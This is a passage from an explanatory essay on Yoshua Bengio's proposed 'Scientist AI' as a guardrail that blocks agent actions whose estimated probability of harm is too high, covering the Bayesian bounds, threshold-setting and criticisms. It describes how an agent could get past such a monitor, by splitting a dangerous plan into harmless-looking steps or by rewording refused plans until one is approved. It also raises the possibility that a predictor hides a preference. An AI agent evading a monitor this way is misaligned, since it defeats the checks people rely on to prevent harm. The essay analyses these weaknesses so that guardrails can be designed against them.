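The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would automate the response completely. He and his colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would have no goals and would only answer questions, unlike the agents that leading AI companies are mostly building, which pursue goals by taking actions. One part would produce theories that could explain the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that any given statement is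 true.

One proposed use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action leads to a specified kind of harm. If the estimate is above a threshold, the guardrail would automatically block the action, like the gate on the riverside road that the mayor cannot open.

The obvious danger is that the estimate is too low. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and other colleagues look for an upper bound on the true probability of harm. In a simplified version of their argument, a predictor gives each of several theories an initial probability. As data arrive, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so theories that predicted the data well become more probable relative to the others. One of the theories is true, but the predictor doesn't know which.

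The true theory's probability can fall through bad luck, but it is unlikely to fall far, because that theory produced the data. The chance that it ever falls below a fraction δ of its initial value is at most δ. The predictor can therefore discard every theory whose probability has fallen that far and take the highest risk of harm given by any of the rest. The true risk is no higher than this with probability at least 1 − δ.

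Here is an example with three theories that all began at one third.

| Theory | Probability now | Risk of harm from the action, if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 8% | 1% |
| C | 2% | 30% |

The ordinary forecast is the weighted average of the three risks, about 0.8%. If the threshold is 2%, the action goes ahead. For a bound that holds with 95% probability, δ is 5%, and the predictor discards theories whose weight has fallen below 1.7%. Theory C is kept, so the bound is 30% and the guardrail blocks the action. For a bound that holds with 90% probability, the cut-off is 3.3%. Theory C is discarded, so the bound falls to 1% and the action goes ahead.

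So whoever chooses δ has as much power as whoever chooses the threshold. Both choices are value judgements of the kind Rudner described.

The bound also assumes that the true theory, or something very close to it, is on the list. If the danger comes from a mechanism that none of the theories includes, the calculation gives no protection. The predictor has to calculate the probabilities correctly, but that takes far too much computation for any realistic set of theories, so a neural network would have to approximate them. Someone also has to define harm well enough for a machine to recognise it. Bengio and his colleagues treat the difficulty of the calculation and the danger of excessive caution as open problems.

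### Who would set the threshold?

None of this mathematics gives a threshold. The company that runs the agent would probably choose its private threshold. A regulator or a compulsory insurer could require a lower one, but would also need to inspect the definition of harm and the value of δ.

The threshold also has to depend on how many actions the agent takes. If the limit is a one-in-a-million chance of harm per action, an agent that takes a million independent actions a day, each exactly at the limit, has a 63% chance of causing the harm on the first day. The guardrail would therefore need a limit on total risk. It would also have to assess whole plans as well as single steps, because an agent can divide a dangerous plan into steps that each look harmless.

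### Criticisms of the predictor

In a 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues concede that even a safe predictor can be used as part of an agent. A simple program could do this by listing a thousand possible actions, asking the predictor which is most likely to make a million dollars, carrying that one out and repeating. The combined system would pursue money even though the predictor has no goals and answers every question honestly.

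The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people will keep turning predictors into agents because agents are more useful than systems that only give information. The best reply is that people could keep their agents and use the same predictor as a guardrail, checking each action for harm before the agent carries it out. But this works only if the agent's builder includes the check, so the owners of a powerful predictor would have to control who can use it and for what. Its safety would then depend as much on these access rules as on the predictor itself.

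Others doubt that a very capable predictor would stay free of goals, since training can produce behaviour that nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues answer that their system would learn to approximate the correct probability, given its data and initial assumptions. Each question has only one correct probability, so with enough computing power the system should be unable to favour an outcome. This argument is reasonable for a perfect version, but a real system would be an approximation, and its errors could reflect a hidden preference.

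An agent can also reword a refused plan and resubmit it until the guardrail approves it. If the guardrail wrongly approved 1% of harmful plans and its errors were independent, the agent would have a 63% chance of getting a harmful plan through within 100 attempts. In practice, the guardrail would probably judge many of the rewordings the same way, so the chance would be lower, but an agent could make those attempts in seconds and would learn which wordings worked. The guardrail should therefore count refusals and stop the agent after a few.

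Finally, nobody would find out what a blocked action would have done, which is the problem of selective labels again. Engineers would hear constantly about useful actions the guardrail had stopped and almost never about disasters it had prevented, so they would face steady pressure to raise the threshold. Companies can also turn such systems off, and Britain's AI Security Institute did so with OpenAI's filters for its tests of Astra.

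### What happens to selective use

Fixing the response prevents some kinds of selective use and gives people a reason to begin others earlier.

| What the user may want to do | Free choice | Pre-agreed trigger | Automatic block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore an unwelcome forecast | Easy | Possible, but visible if the agreement is public | Impossible while the block is on |
| Ask other forecasters for a better number | Easy | Useless if the agreement names the forecaster | Useless, but an agent may reword its plan |
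| Pick a lenient forecaster or question | At any time | Only while writing the agreement | Only while designing the system |
| Give the forecaster flattering evidence | Possible | Possible, and more rewarding near the threshold | Possible, and more rewarding near the threshold |
| Change the limit | There is none | Possible at each revision | Possible for whoever controls the settings |

Making these choices earlier is still an improvement. Before anyone knows the forecast, a company can't tell which threshold will stop its favourite project, so it has less reason to argue for a bad one. Outsiders also have time to object. But a company that plans only one kind of product can guess the forecasts fairly well, and it will then negotiate over the threshold as hard as it would have argued over the launch.

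The humanitarian record is also less relevant to such a company than it looks. An aid trigger releases money to people who already want to spend it on helping others, while a trigger that stops a launch takes profit away from people who want to go ahead, so they will look much harder for a way around it. Anthropic, for example, needed nobody else's consent to drop its promise to pause in February 2026.

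The rule for changing the threshold therefore matters at least as much as the threshold itself. A company could agree with its regulator or insurer that a looser threshold will apply only to projects it has not yet started, while a stricter one will apply at once. The company could then correct a bad threshold, but it couldn't loosen the threshold to approve a launch that had just failed the test.
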